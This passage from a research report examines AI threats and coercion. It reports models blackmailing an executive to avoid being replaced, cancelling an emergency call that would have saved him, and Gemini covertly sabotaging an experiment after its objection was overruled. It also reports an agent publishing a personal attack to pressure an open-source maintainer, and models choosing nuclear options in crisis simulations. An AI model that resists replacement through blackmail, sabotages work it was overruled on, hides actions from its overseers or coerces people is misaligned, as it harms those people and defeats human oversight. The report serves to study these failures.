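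GPT-5.2 hardly ever chose nuclear use in the benchmark, but it did so in all of Payne's games that had deadlines. Part of the difference is that a long game offers many chances to escalate. According to the LessWrong post, even the most aggressive model in Payne's games chose a limited nuclear strike or something more severe in at most 11 percent of its actions. The games' scoring and deadlines, which the benchmark lacked, probably explain some of the remaining difference.

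Jensen and colleagues also tested whether higher stakes made nuclear options more attractive. They added text telling the models that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or attack rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but didn't change significantly for the other five models. The three increases are consistent with the effect of a larger G, but because the added text also suggested a nuclear strike, the experiment can't separate the effect of that suggestion from the effect of higher stakes.

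The country a model was advising made a larger difference. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily bias, since some countries' real policies allow earlier nuclear use than others'.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness and shuffled the order of the options each time, but the inconsistency still suggests an unexpected way for an AI's threat to leave something to chance. If a model would carry out a threat in one run out of five, a target could not dismiss the threat by working out the model's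 best choice. The target would also have to worry that the model might attack even if the target complied.

Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and a single multiple-choice question can't show whether a target would believe a threat or give in to it. The options also lacked detail, so the benchmark doesn't measure how a model responds when the demand is small and the punishment is enormous.

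### Blackmail over a shutdown

In the best-known experiments on threats by AI systems, the threatened harm was small. Anthropic tested 16 models in June 2025 by giving them control of an invented company's email. Salib's *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025) describes the main scenario, in which the model learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to replace the model that afternoon. The model may also learn from other emails that colleagues have already failed to change his mind.

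Leading models from five companies blackmailed Kyle in 79 to 96 percent of runs. In one message, Claude told him to cancel "the 5pm wipe" or everyone concerned would learn about the affair. None of the models tried blackmail when they weren't threatened with replacement, so the prospect of being replaced seems to have prompted the blackmail, although the scenario left the models few other ways to prevent it.

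The disproportion problem hardly arises here. The model could expose Kyle by sending an email and was about to be wiped anyway, so C was close to zero. If exposing him had even a slight chance of discrediting his decision, G would exceed C. Kyle would also lose little by keeping an old program running for a while, at least if he didn't realise how dangerous it was. He would have more reason to doubt the model's promise of silence than its threat, as with any stolen secret.

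In a more extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. On average the models cancelled it about 60 percent of the time. They didn't threaten Kyle first, and had no need to, because they could stop him directly. Salib notes that models may recognise such contrived scenarios as tests, but that they misbehaved less when they suspected a test.

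### How later training changed the results

Anthropic later investigated why its models had resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations in which the model couldn't take actions. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction.

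Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked just as well.

According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail people in these tests. This is weaker evidence than it seems for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on similar scenarios. In situations unlike those it was trained on, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models. A model that has learned not to blackmail an executive might still threaten a city to get what it demands.

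Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In Payne's games, the same model played fictional leaders called President Alpha and Premier Beta. Its training may have restrained it less in those roles than if it had been acting as itself.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models than those in Payne's games and the blackmail tests, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in new scenarios. In one scenario, Gemini had objected to an AI experiment and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing essential data with zeros. In one of those runs, it wrote that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, who would probably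 restart it. A threat would also have alerted the team. In 12 of the 20 runs, though, Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test, so it may not behave the same way in real work.

### A case outside the laboratory

Lynch and colleagues also describe a real case in which an AI agent called MJ Rathbun tried to coerce a volunteer who maintained matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives AI agents broad permissions and tools for personal use. After the volunteer rejected a change it had proposed to the library, the agent published an article attacking him personally to get him to reverse his decision.

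The demand was modest, as in the cases this report is about, but so was the harm. The agent also attacked first instead of offering to stay silent if the maintainer accepted its code. The maintainer therefore did not have to wonder whether it would carry out the threat, only whether it would stop if he gave in.
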